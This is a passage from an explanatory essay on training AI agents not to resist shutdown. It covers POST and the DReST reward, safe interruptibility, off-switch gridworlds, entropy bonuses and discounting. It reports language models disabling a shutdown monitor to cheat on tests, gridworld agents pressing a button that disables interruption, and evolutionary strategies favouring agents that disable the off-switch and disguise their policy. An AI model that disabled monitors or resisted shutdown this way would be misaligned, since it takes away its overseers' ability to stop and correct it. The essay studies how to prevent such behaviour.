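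Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, with prompts alone. The models had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told only to pass the tests without getting caught, they used a command to disable the monitor in 73% of cases. With a prompt based on the transformation, they did so in 1%. But that prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the rate may have dropped only because they followed an explicit instruction. Hudson leaves training a language model on the transformed reward to future work.

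## Training an agent to have no preference between some outcomes

Utility indifference and Hudson's transformation start with an agent that would gain from staying on, and adjust its rewards so that it doesn't act on that incentive. Thornley and colleagues instead try to train an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down. It would still have goals, but it would prefer one outcome to another only when both take the same amount of time.

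### Ties and gaps

Suppose an agent on the coin board sometimes takes the short episode with the 2-coin and sometimes the long episode with the 3-coin. It may rate the two exactly equal, which decision theorists call *indifference*, or it may not rank them at all, which they call a *preferential gap*. An agent with any preferential gaps has incomplete preferences.

A designer can't tell from a single pair of options whether an agent is indifferent or has a preferential gap, because the agent chooses at random in both cases. The small-improvement test makes one option slightly better. For example, the designer replaces the 3-coin in the long episode with a coin worth 3.1, and the agent always picks the improved long episode over the original. An indifferent agent must now also always pick the improved long episode over the short one, since it is better than something exactly as good as the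 short one. An agent with a preferential gap can still choose between them at random.

The test only works if the same agent makes all three choices. The agent must choose at random between the two original options, reliably prefer an improved version of one option to the original, and still choose at random between the improved version and the other option.

A big enough bonus closes most gaps. Someone torn between two jobs may stay torn if one offers another $100 a year, but probably not if it offers another $1 million. For shutdown, Thornley and colleagues want a gap that no bonus can close. With a tie, any small change in what the agent could achieve by staying on would give it a preference. Utility indifference preserves the tie by continually correcting the utilities, which isn't necessary with a gap.

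### What POST requires

The condition that Thornley and colleagues want agents to satisfy is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two clauses:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The first clause allows the agent to be useful, because it can prefer the 2-coin to the 1-coin among short episodes and the 3-coin to either among long episodes. POST doesn't require these particular preferences, so an agent with bad goals can satisfy it too. This is why Thornley and colleagues think POST could work when other training has failed. They concede that POST might be hard to instil for the same reasons as good goals, but they expect it to be easier because it is much simpler.

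An agent that never pressed the button that delays shutdown would always choose the short episode, and so would have a preference for shorter trajectories. A designer worried about shutdown might want this behavior, but a more capable version of the agent might accept losses to get itself shut down sooner, which it could do by behaving badly on purpose.

### From POST to not resisting shutdown

An agent that satisfies POST chooses at random between short and long episodes, but Thornley and colleagues argue that this does not mean it would resist shutdown about half the time. They say that a capable agent in the real world never chooses between episodes whose lengths are certain. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise that probability, and it would accept bets against that length on any terms. A competent agent therefore gives every length some probability,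 whatever it does, and resisting shutdown only changes how likely each length is.

The argument that such an agent won't resist shutdown has five premises:

1. The agent satisfies POST.
2. *Negative Dominance*: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.
3. *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts* (ILPACS): if the agent has no preference between several lotteries, it prefers not to pay to shift probability between them.
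4. *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* (ReSIC): whenever the agent could resist shutdown, it could instead allow it and do better for at least one length and no worse for any other.
5. *Maximality*: the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest.

Under POST, the agent has no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. By Negative Dominance, it therefore has no preference between a lottery over short trajectories and a lottery over long ones. Each option in a real choice is a mixture of such lotteries, one for each length. ILPACS then implies Neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More exactly, if two options give nonzero probability to the same lengths, and one is better for some length and no worse for any other, the agent always chooses that one, regardless of how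 likely each length is.

The next table applies this to an agent that can resist shutdown at a cost of 0.1 coins.

| Option | Chance of a short trajectory | Coins if short | Chance of a long trajectory | Coins if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 99% | 2 | 1% | 3 |
| Resist shutdown | 1% | 1.9 | 99% | 2.9 |

An agent that maximizes expected coins resists shutdown, because resisting averages 2.89 coins and allowing shutdown averages 2.01. A neutral agent instead compares 2 coins with 1.9 and 3 with 2.9, and allows shutdown because doing so gives more coins in both comparisons. ReSIC says that nearly all real opportunities to resist are like this one, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could spend on its goals. Maximality extends the result to cases with more than two options.

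Thornley and colleagues also prove that the agent has no preference between lotteries that share only some of their lengths, assuming that its preferences are neither circular nor arbitrary. They describe six gambles arranged in a circle. Each is better than the next in two of three equally likely cases and unranked against it in the third. An agent that considered only the cases it could compare would therefore have circular preferences. Neutrality doesn't need this result, because the lotteries it relies on have no lengths in common.

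### Why an agent would refuse to pay

Most of the argument depends on ILPACS. Thornley and colleagues illustrate it with an ice-cream shop that spins a wheel to decide which flavour a customer gets. A customer who has no preference among the flavours won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

They also expect training to remove violations. For example, a user won't mind if a coffee-fetching agent picks at random between two identical cups. But paying the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely would waste the user's money, so training would discourage it.

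Their most formal defence is that an agent that violates ILPACS incurs a cost it could avoid without changing its overall chance of each trajectory length. Suppose the agent faces two situations equally often. In the first, it can freely choose a short or a long trajectory, and it picks each half the time. In the second, each length is 50% likely by default, but the agent always incurs a small cost to make the long one 90% likely. Overall, it gets a long trajectory 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70% of the time. It could get the same 70% by choosing the long trajectory 90% of the time in the first situation and leaving the probabilities unchanged in the second. This policy avoids the cost, so it dominates the original one.

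ReSIC has exceptions, because some ways of resisting shutdown help the agent with its task. The robot that could dismantle its brake and use the parts is one example. Dismantling the brake is better if the robot keeps running and worse if it has to stop, so Neutrality doesn't determine which option the robot chooses.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) derives a stronger condition called Neutrality+, under which the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores the probability distribution over lengths. A robot that met this condition would keep the brake if it gave running and stopping equal weight, as it does under causal indifference. With the same numbers as before, it would dismantle the brake if it gave running a weight above 80%.

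The choices used in training also differ from the choices that matter. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent in the real world never knows exactly how long it will run before shutdown, whereas on the boards it knows the exact length of each episode. The five premises are meant to connect training to real-world behavior, but they call the argument "somewhat speculative". They propose testing it with buttons that delay shutdown only some of the time, and checking whether agents built on language models satisfy ILPACS and Maximality.

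### The DReST reward

Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward makes a random policy the only optimal one, which is an obstacle to training an agent to choose at random. Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) avoids this obstacle by making the reward depend on earlier episodes that the agent can't remember.

The agent plays the same board several times. Thornley and colleagues call each run a *mini-episode* and the whole series a *meta-episode*. When the agent collects a coin, its reward is

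λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m

The symbols are:

- c: the value of the coin.
- m: the largest total value, after ordinary discounting, that the agent could have collected in a mini-episode of the length it chose.
- i: the number of the current mini-episode, starting from 1.
- a: how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the meta-episode.
- k: how many different lengths are available on the board.
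- λ: a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m puts the rewards for short and long mini-episodes on the same scale. Ignoring discounting, the 2-coin in a short mini-episode and the 3-coin in a long one both give c/m = 1. The 1-coin in a short mini-episode gives 0.5, so the agent still has a reason to take the better coin.

The other factor makes a length less rewarding each time the agent repeats it. If the agent had chosen all lengths equally often, it would have chosen each one (i−1)/k times by now. The factor is below 1 for lengths chosen more often than that and above 1 for lengths chosen less often.

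Take two mini-episodes with λ = 0.9 and k = 2, and suppose the agent always collects the best coin for the length it chooses. In the first mini-episode the exponent is 0, so it gets 1 whichever length it chooses. In the second:

- If it repeats the length, a = 1 and the reward is 0.9^(1 − ½) = 0.949.
- If it switches, a = 0 and the reward is 0.9^(0 − ½) = 1.054.

An agent with a memory would always switch, but an agent without one can't tell which mini-episode it is in, so it has to use the same probabilities in both. If it chooses the long mini-episode with probability p, it switches with probability 2p(1 − p), and its expected reward in the second mini-episode is 0.949 + 0.105 × 2p(1 − p). This is 0.949 if it always chooses the same length, 0.968 if it chooses one length 90% of the time, and a maximum of 1.001 if it chooses each length half the time.

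### NEUTRALITY and USEFULNESS

Thornley and colleagues measure the two clauses of POST separately. NEUTRALITY is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's distribution over lengths:

NEUTRALITY = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Here P(l) is the probability that the agent ends up with length l, so with two lengths the highest possible score is 1.

USEFULNESS is the share of the available coins that the agent can expect to collect, where "available" means available in the length it chose:

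USEFULNESS = Σ P(l) × (expected coins given l) / (most coins possible given l)

Without discounting, an agent that always presses the button and takes the 3-coin has a USEFULNESS of 1 and a NEUTRALITY of 0. An agent that presses half the time and takes the best coin either way scores 1 on both. If this second agent took the 1-coin in short episodes instead of the 2-coin, its USEFULNESS would fall to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

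NEUTRALITY depends only on the final distribution of episode lengths. On one of Thornley and colleagues' boards, the agent has many chances to head towards the longer or the shorter episode, and the trained agent's probabilities even out only over the whole route. On another, the trained agent makes the same moves every time until the last moment, when it chooses at random. NEUTRALITY also can't be used to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, because both can produce an even split.

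### The optimality theorem and its limits

Thornley and colleagues state that in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, a policy that maximizes expected DReST return has the highest possible USEFULNESS and NEUTRALITY. The USEFULNESS claim is easy to prove because the factor λ^(a − (i−1)/k) is always positive, so collecting a larger share of the coins for any trajectory length raises the return.

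To prove the claim about NEUTRALITY, they start with a policy that favours one length. They even out its choice in the last mini-episode, then in the last two, and so on back to the first, and argue that every step raises the expected return. An agent without memory couldn't follow the policies in between, but the proof needs them only for comparison. Evening out the choice in a mini-episode does raise the expected reward in that mini-episode, because the agent has probably chosen the favoured length more often in earlier mini-episodes, so that length now gives less reward.

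The proof also wrongly assumes that choosing between the lengths more evenly in one mini-episode never lowers the expected reward in later ones. Suppose the agent has finished two mini-episodes and will choose each length with equal probability in the third. If it has used each length once, the third gives a reward of 1. If it has used the same length twice, the third gives 0.9 for repeating it and 1.111 for switching, an average of 1.006. The agent gains slightly from having neglected a length because the reward for that length rises by more than the reward for the other falls.

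In a long meta-episode, this can outweigh the benefit of an even split. If an agent chooses a length with probability p, the average λ^a for that length at mini-episode i is (1 − p + λp)^(i−1), so the expected total is easy to calculate. The table assumes λ = 0.9, two lengths and perfect coin collection.

| Mini-episodes | Even split | 68% one length, 32% the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
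| 32 | 32.7 | 31.0 |
| 64 | 66.9 | 67.6 |

With 64 mini-episodes, the number Thornley and colleagues used, the agent does best by choosing one length about 68% of the time and the other about 32%, which gives a NEUTRALITY of 0.90. The theorem therefore holds only for short meta-episodes, although they claim it holds for all. The loss of NEUTRALITY here is modest, but with a smaller λ or a longer meta-episode, the best policy would favour one length more strongly.

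### The tabular experiment

The study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, tested DReST on the coin board. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents on the ordinary reward and ten on DReST, all with REINFORCE. (Methods that only estimate the value of each action don't normally learn random policies.) For the DReST agents, they set λ to 0.9 and ran 2,048 meta-episodes of 64 mini-episodes each, so both groups got the same amount of training.

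| Average after training (standard deviation) | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|
| NEUTRALITY | 0.199 (0.043) | 0.995 (0.005) |
| USEFULNESS | 0.936 (0.010) | 0.900 (0.011) |

The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time, collecting the 3-coin when they pressed it and the 2-coin when they didn't. Their NEUTRALITY of 0.995 corresponds to a split of about 54 to 46, much closer to even than that of the policy with the highest total return. This is probably because REINFORCE updated the agents on the reward from each mini-episode separately. An agent trained this way gets no credit for making a neglected trajectory length more valuable later, so it moves towards whichever length currently gives more reward.

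The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents. Training over whole meta-episodes did not require many times more experience, because the agents learned about both coins and lengths from each mini-episode. Thornley and colleagues describe this as a small "shutdownability tax", though the term covers only the extra training needed.

Results were similar on eight other boards, again with ten agents for each reward. On one of them, the agent could reach the 3-coin only in the short episode, and the long episode had only a 1-coin. The ordinary agents always chose the short episode, while the DReST agents varied the length. On another, the 3-coin was so far away that neither group learned to collect it. The ordinary agents collected a 2-coin in the long episode, and the DReST agents chose at random between that coin and a 1-coin in the short episode. Their NEUTRALITY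 was high although their USEFULNESS was not, so an agent can learn to vary its episode length without finding the best option for each length.

λ and the meta-episode length had to be chosen with some care. Thornley and colleagues trained eight agents on each of 40 combinations. With a high λ or few mini-episodes, the agents had too little incentive to vary the length. With a low λ or many mini-episodes, training became unstable, because the rewards for a length the agent had rarely chosen grew extremely large. After 63 mini-episodes of one length, switching multiplies the reward by about 28 if λ = 0.9, and by about 3 billion if λ = 0.5. Thornley and colleagues capped rewards at 5 in this test to limit the problem.

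### Coins of unequal value

To divide by m, the designer must know the most that the agent could achieve in each episode length. This is easy on a small board but unrealistic for an agent that runs a business or does research. Thornley and colleagues therefore tested the reward without this division. They used a board with one coin for each episode length. The short episode's coin was always worth 1, and the long episode's coin ranged from 0.01 to 100. The reward for a coin was λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c, with λ still at 0.9.

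NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 as long as the long episode's coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. An agent that chooses one length about 89% of the time has a NEUTRALITY of 0.5, so some of these agents strongly favoured one length. In an earlier version of the paper, Thornley and colleagues show typical policies that favour the short episode when the coin is worth 0.1, split evenly when it is worth 1, and favour the long episode when it is worth 10. They conclude that a rough estimate of m would be enough, and that a lower λ would widen the range. But a lower λ also makes training less stable.

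This experiment isn't a small-improvement test, though it resembles one, because Thornley and colleagues trained ten new agents for every coin value. If one agent splits its choices evenly when both coins are worth 1, and a different agent splits almost evenly when one coin is worth 1.1, we still don't know what either would do if someone improved its options. Both results are compatible with each agent having been trained to treat the options on its own board as equally good.

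The evidence from the other boards has the same problem. On one board, DReST agents always chose a long episode with a 2-coin over a long episode with a 1-coin, but chose at random between that 2-coin episode and a short episode with a 1-coin. On another board, DReST agents chose at random between long and short episodes that both had a 1-coin. If a single agent made all these choices, it would pass the small-improvement test and so must have a gap. But Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each board, and say only that they expect a single agent to behave the same way. Cullen and colleagues later trained single neural networks on many boards.

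### Money pumps and dominated plans

Economists and philosophers have long objected that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for the long episode with the 3-coin, and someone offers to swap it for a ticket for the short episode with the 2-coin. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. For the same reason, it may then accept a swap for a ticket for the long episode with the 1-coin. It now holds a ticket that it ranks below its original one, which it could have kept. This is called a *money pump*, because the other party could charge the agent to undo the swaps and then start again.

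The agent can protect itself by planning ahead and sticking to the plan. If it remembers that it gave up the 3-coin ticket, it can refuse any later ticket that it ranks below it. It can do this without ranking short episodes against long ones.

A more serious worry is that the agent will adopt a plan that makes it behave as if it had complete preferences. *Why Not Subagents?*, a forum post written partly in response to Thornley's proposal, argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to precommit or modify themselves in ways that complete their preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen replies that such agents needn't follow strictly dominated strategies, and offers several supporting theorems.

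In a small example, an agent faces two boards equally often. Board A offers 1 coin in the short episode or 10 in the long one, and board B offers 10 coins in the short episode or 1 in the long one. If the agent chooses at random on both boards, half of its episodes are short and half are long, and it averages 5.5 coins in each kind. If it always chooses the long episode on A and the short one on B, the split between lengths is the same, but it gets 10 coins every time. This second plan earns more coins at each length without changing how likely each length is, so an agent that satisfies POST should prefer it. But an agent that follows this plan reliably chooses one length over the other on each board, so its choices no longer satisfy POST.

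Petersen's point that the agent can avoid dominated strategies doesn't remove this problem, because the plan that isn't dominated is the one with reliable choices. The example is also a problem for Thornley and colleagues' formal defence of ILPACS. They expect capable agents to avoid dominated policies, and by their own definition choosing at random on both boards is dominated. An agent following a similar plan for shutdown could resist when extra time is worth a lot and shut down early when it is worth little.

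DReST discourages such plans during training. It compares each choice with the agent's earlier choices on the same board, so an agent that always picked the long episode on board A would receive less and less reward for doing so. It is still an open question whether an agent that can reflect on its whole policy would keep choosing randomly, and much of the case for POST depends on the answer.

### Agents that remember

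The derivation of the even split assumed that the agent can't remember earlier mini-episodes. With 64 mini-episodes and λ = 0.9, an agent that could remember them might choose the long episode 32 times and then the short one 32 times. It would earn about 102 in total, compared with 67 for an agent that splits evenly at random. It would still choose each length equally often overall, but each choice would be predictable, so by Thornley and colleagues' definition it would have a preference each time.

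On the coin board the designer can easily prevent this, because the agent sees only its position, the coins and the button. It would be harder with an agent that keeps notes, sees the date or can find traces of its earlier work, because the designer would have to reset all of these between mini-episodes. The agent can have a memory after training, when there is no longer a DReST reward for it to exploit.

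### What USEFULNESS leaves out

Thorstad objects that USEFULNESS hides a large loss in performance. In the earlier example with a coin worth 100, the ordinary agent collects nearly twice as much as the DReST agent. Both still have a USEFULNESS of 1, because each gets everything available in the time it has chosen, and the measure doesn't count the loss from choosing too little time.

He compares the DReST agent to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying his taxes or he won't, and that either way he would be better off having kept the money. The mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can with each length but ignores that pressing the button would give it more time.

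Thornley and colleagues deliberately defined USEFULNESS this way. If it only counted coins, an agent could get the top score on the example board only by always pressing the button, which would reflect the preference they want to avoid. As Thorstad notes, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure differs from ordinary usefulness, so the two sides largely agree about what the numbers measure. The "small" shutdownability tax refers to the extra training needed, while Thorstad's "safety tax" refers to what the agent achieves afterwards.

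This drawback may arise less often in practice than on the coin board, since an agent at work wouldn't normally be able to choose its own lifespan by stepping on a square. But the Neutrality condition has its own drawbacks. For example, a delivery robot with a low battery would lose time by recharging, so it would deliver slightly less whether its working day turned out short or long. The only benefit would be to make a long day more likely, so a neutral robot wouldn't recharge. The designer can fix this by rewarding recharging as part of the job, but would need to anticipate every such case.

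Thorstad concludes that designers should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting these losses. Thornley and colleagues would accept them to gain a second line of defence. An agent that never resists shutdown but neglects its own upkeep may be acceptable when the system could do great harm, but not when it is a delivery robot.

### Other ways to train the same disposition

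Thornley and colleagues name three alternatives to compare with DReST in future work. They haven't reported results for any of the three, but the coin board can roughly illustrate how each would work.

*Constrained policy optimization* would maximize the reward from coins while keeping NEUTRALITY above a set minimum. This lets the designer choose directly how random the agent must be. But if the reward is the plain value of the coins, the agent will press the button as often as the limit allows, which is about 68% of the time with a minimum of 0.9 bits.

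The designer could also penalize the agent for departing from a random reference policy, but a suitable reference is hard to find. A policy that moves in all four directions equally often seldom reaches the button, so most of its episodes are short. The penalty would also discourage the agent from heading straight for a coin, since always moving in one direction differs from that policy just as much as always choosing one length does. A suitable reference would choose the episode length at random but otherwise act purposefully, so it would already be nearly the agent the designer is trying to train.

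The most direct approach is to maximize a weighted sum of USEFULNESS and NEUTRALITY. On the coin board an agent can get the top score on both at once, so the weights affect how it learns but not which policy is best. In effect, the agent would receive a bonus of −log₂ P(l) for choosing length l. If it currently chose the long episode 80% of the time, the bonus would be 0.32 for another long episode and 2.32 for a short one. DReST creates an incentive to neglect a length in long meta-episodes. The direct approach avoids this incentive and doesn't require the agent to forget anything between runs. However, the designer has to know the agent's current probability of choosing each length. The designer can easily calculate this from a table of action probabilities, but would have to estimate it from many runs for a more complex agent. DReST needs only a count of the lengths the agent has already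 chosen.

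## How the learning algorithm changes the preference learned

Even with an ordinary reward, the preference an agent learns depends on the learning algorithm. Two algorithms can train on the same board with the same reward and produce agents that reliably take different routes.

The standard example is *cliff walking*, an exercise from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. The agent has to get from one bottom corner of a grid to the other, and a cliff fills the squares between them. In the version in UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021), the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. On the textbook's grid of four rows and twelve columns, the route along the edge takes 13 steps and the route along the top row takes 17. While it learns, the agent makes a random move 10% of the time to explore. *Temporal Difference Learning*,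 an online tutorial, shows that an agent trained with Q-learning walks along the edge, while one trained with SARSA takes the top row. Zhong found the same difference in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*.

Both algorithms keep an estimate of the future return for each action in each state. After every step they move the latest estimate towards a target, and the targets differ in one term:

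- Q-learning: the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.
- SARSA: the reward plus γ times the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next.

(SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five things that the update uses.)

Suppose that on a square at the edge, the estimates are −10 for moving right, −12 for moving up or left, and −112 for stepping off. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning's target for the move onto this square is −1 − 10 = −11. Under SARSA, the agent next moves right with probability 0.925 and in each other direction with probability 0.025, so the target averages −13.65. Over the ten squares above the cliff, the agent has about a 22% chance of falling, and a fall loses far more reward than four extra steps. The Q-learning agent falls just as often if it takes that route in training, but it estimates the return it could get if it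 never moved at random.

The SARSA agent maximizes expected points, given that it sometimes moves at random. It looks cautious because of those random moves, not because it is risk-averse in the sense of having a concave utility function. If the designer later stops both the random moves and the learning, the agent will keep taking the top row and lose four points for no benefit. If the random moves are instead phased out during training, the two algorithms end up learning the same path. Walking one row back from the edge takes two extra steps, which lose more points than the falls do once random moves make up less than about 0.8% of the total.

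SARSA is an *on-policy* algorithm because it learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including its random moves. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it learns the value of the best behaviour, even when the agent behaves differently.

### Safe interruptibility

The learning algorithm affects whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Fetching therefore averages 0.5 per trip, less than the reward for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The designer wanted it to prefer fetching, but the interruptions accidentally changed that preference.

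Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. When an operator interrupts, a fixed *interruption policy* picks the action in place of the agent's own policy. A learning algorithm is *safely interruptible* if, however often this happens, the agent's own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. The agent must still be able to explore enough, so the probability of interruption can rise towards 1 only slowly.

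A small example with discount factor γ = 0.5 shows which algorithms qualify. In the first of two rooms, one action earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there. The other earns 1 and leads to the second room, where the agent can earn 1 at every step unless an operator forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, going to the second room is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in the first is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, going is worth at most 1.75, so staying is better.

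SARSA learns values that include the effect of the interruptions, so its agent stays in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still gives the second room a value of 2, because its target uses the best action there even when the operator is about to override that action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and SARSA isn't. They give a corrected version of SARSA, called Safe Sarsa, whose update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

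Deleting the interrupted episodes wouldn't solve the problem, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if operators step in mainly when something is going wrong, the remaining episodes make risky behaviour look better than it is.

Like utility indifference, Q-learning gives a robot no reason to keep a brake that it needs only for stopping. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, which an agent should prepare for but won't if it ignores interruptions.

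### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction on neural networks. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point per timestep. To reach the goal, it had to cross a square where, half the time, an interruption held it in place until the episode ended after 100 timesteps. The agent could take a longer route to step on a button that disabled the interruption.

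They trained Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, and A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, for a million timesteps each. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions and took the shorter route, as the theory predicted. (These results leave out the worst quarter of the 20 training runs, partly because A2C was unstable.)

Rainbow's result depended on which move the code recorded during an interruption. When an interruption replaced the agent's move left with a move up, Leike and colleagues had to make the algorithm record the move up. If it had recorded the move left, the agent would have learned that moving left on that square often fails to take it left, which is a reason to press the button.

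### Later work on interruptions

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, proposed moving an interrupted agent into a simulation where it continues its task, so that it loses no reward from the interruption. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the theory to several agents that learn at the same time without communicating. It left neural networks to future work and warned that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions lead the agents into.

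Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, explained why no single algorithm is right for every kind of interference. They compared the off-switch with another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, in which the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated future reward as if it could still walk straight to the gold. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a SARSA update, it left the whisky alone. Langlois and Everitt point out that algorithms that ignore changes to the agent's actions correctly leave the off-switch alone but wrongly drink the whisky, while algorithms that account for those changes do the opposite in both cases.

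The designer can still treat different kinds of interference differently by choosing which action the algorithm records. If it records the action the agent intended, it treats the interference as part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. If it records the action the agent carried out, Q-learning ignores the interference, which is what the designer wants for the off-switch.

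Evolutionary strategies keep whichever policies score best overall, so they select for anything that raises the score, including ways of making an overseer less likely to step in. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that summarizes Langlois and Everitt's analysis, reports that these strategies favour agents that disable the off-switch and also disguise their policy.

This work is of limited use for current language models. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that the policy-gradient methods PPO and GRPO dominate, while value-based methods like Q-learning remain largely unexplored. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether designers could make policy-gradient methods safely interruptible, and Thornley and colleagues say that the approach doesn't work with these methods. They add that a safely interruptible algorithm only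 ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent could still start to avoid shutdown in new situations. They and Hudson both changed the reward instead.

### Choosing at random in one place and not in another

An agent that satisfies POST should choose at random between a short and a long episode, but always take the best coin within each. A standard value-based method can't learn to choose at random because it always picks the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates are 0.998 for the short episode and 1.003 for the long one, it picks the long one every time. A reward that penalizes repetition, such as DReST, might make the agent switch between lengths during training, but its choice at any moment would still be predictable.

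Forcing the agent to make some random moves doesn't help, because they occur everywhere, including on the way to the right coin. Leike and colleagues saw one agent, Rainbow, depend on random moves in a game with two boxes. An opponent hid the reward in the box that the agent seemed less likely to choose, so the best strategy was to choose at random. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until a random exploratory move carried it to one of the boxes. This worked reasonably well until random moves fell to 1% of the total. A2C, which learns probabilities directly, learned to choose at random and did almost as well as possible.

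A designer could instead turn the estimates into probabilities with a *softmax*, which gives an action with estimate Q a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ). The temperature τ controls how random the choices are. Suppose two coins in the same episode length have values of 1.0 and 0.9, and the temperature is 0.1. The probabilities are then

e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁹) ≈ 0.73 and e⁹/(e¹⁰ + e⁹) ≈ 0.27

With softmax, the agent takes the worse coin more than a quarter of the time, even if its estimates are perfect. Thornley and colleagues reject softmax because the probability of an unwanted action never falls to zero.

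Lowering the temperature to 0.02 reduces the probability of choosing the worse coin to less than 1%. If the estimates for the two episode lengths differ by 0.01, the agent splits between them 62 to 38, which might be good enough on a small board. But if two coins within the same episode length differ by only 0.01, the agent will also choose the worse one 38% of the time. Softmax depends only on the difference in value, so it gives the same probabilities whether that difference is between coins or between episode lengths.

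Policy-gradient methods can hold the choice of length near 50% while pushing the choice of coin towards 100%, because they adjust the probabilities in each state separately.

### Entropy bonuses and entropy collapse

A policy-gradient method can represent an even split between episode lengths, but an ordinary reward won't maintain it. If both lengths always earn 1, REINFORCE raises the probability of whichever length the agent has just chosen. These changes cancel out on average, but nothing restores the even split, so the probabilities drift. Once one length becomes rare, the agent hardly ever tries it again. This is one form of *entropy collapse*, in which a policy becomes nearly deterministic too early. Another is settling on the 2-coin before finding the 3-coin.

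The usual remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which adds β times the policy's entropy to what the algorithm maximizes. For a single choice, the best policy under this combined objective is exactly the softmax policy with temperature β. With β = 0.1 and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the agent again chooses 73% to 27%, but this time that split is optimal under the training objective, so the bonus has changed the preference that the reward expressed.

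Designers usually avoid this by reducing the bonus during training. Leike and colleagues started with β between 0.01 and 0.1 and, in several gridworlds including the off-switch one, lowered it to 0.01 or 0. The resulting policies were less random and had higher returns. Reducing the bonus suits an agent that should always pick the best option. But if the agent should keep choosing at random between some options, the reward has to give it an incentive to do so once the bonus is gone, as DReST does.

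An entropy bonus can also create a preference for longer episodes. If the designer adds the bonus to the reward at every timestep, the agent collects it more often in a longer episode. Four equally likely moves have an entropy of 1.39 nats, so with β = 0.1, four extra timesteps can add up to 0.55 to the return. This would undermine training an agent to have no preference about episode length. A bonus for NEUTRALITY would avoid this problem because it wouldn't grow with the number of timesteps.

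### Discounting as an unintended preference

Designers often discount future rewards for technical reasons, but an agent trained this way still learns to prefer earlier rewards to later ones. Leike and colleagues' gridworlds had no discounting, for example, but their agents used a discount factor of 0.99 per timestep as "an optimization trick" to keep the value estimates from diverging.

With a discount factor of 0.95, each added turn takes 5% off all the reward that comes after it, whatever the agent does in that turn, and ten added turns take off about 40%. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on language models that use apps to carry out tasks, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and switching off the others. Their method, also called ProCredit, reruns the task's acceptance checks after each turn and rewards the turn for any progress. The table shows the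 share of test tasks that Qwen3.5 models of three sizes completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | No discounting (γ = 1) | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 78.7% | 65.1% |

The models trained with discounting took fewer turns and often stopped before finishing. On the hardest tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model's average fell from 31.2 turns to 24.1, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. This happened because discounting favored shorter attempts during training. When all attempts at a task succeeded, the shortest one received the highest average credit more than 90% of the time, compared with at most 15.5% when Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit without discounting.

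The discounted results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 7.4 points, so the small difference at 4 billion parameters could be due to chance. The drops in the larger models' performance are less likely to be. GiGPO, an earlier method with a default discount factor of 0.95, also did better without discounting at 35 billion parameters, with a success rate of 74.4% against 57.0%. Anyone who used the default was training models to prefer short attempts, probably unintentionally.

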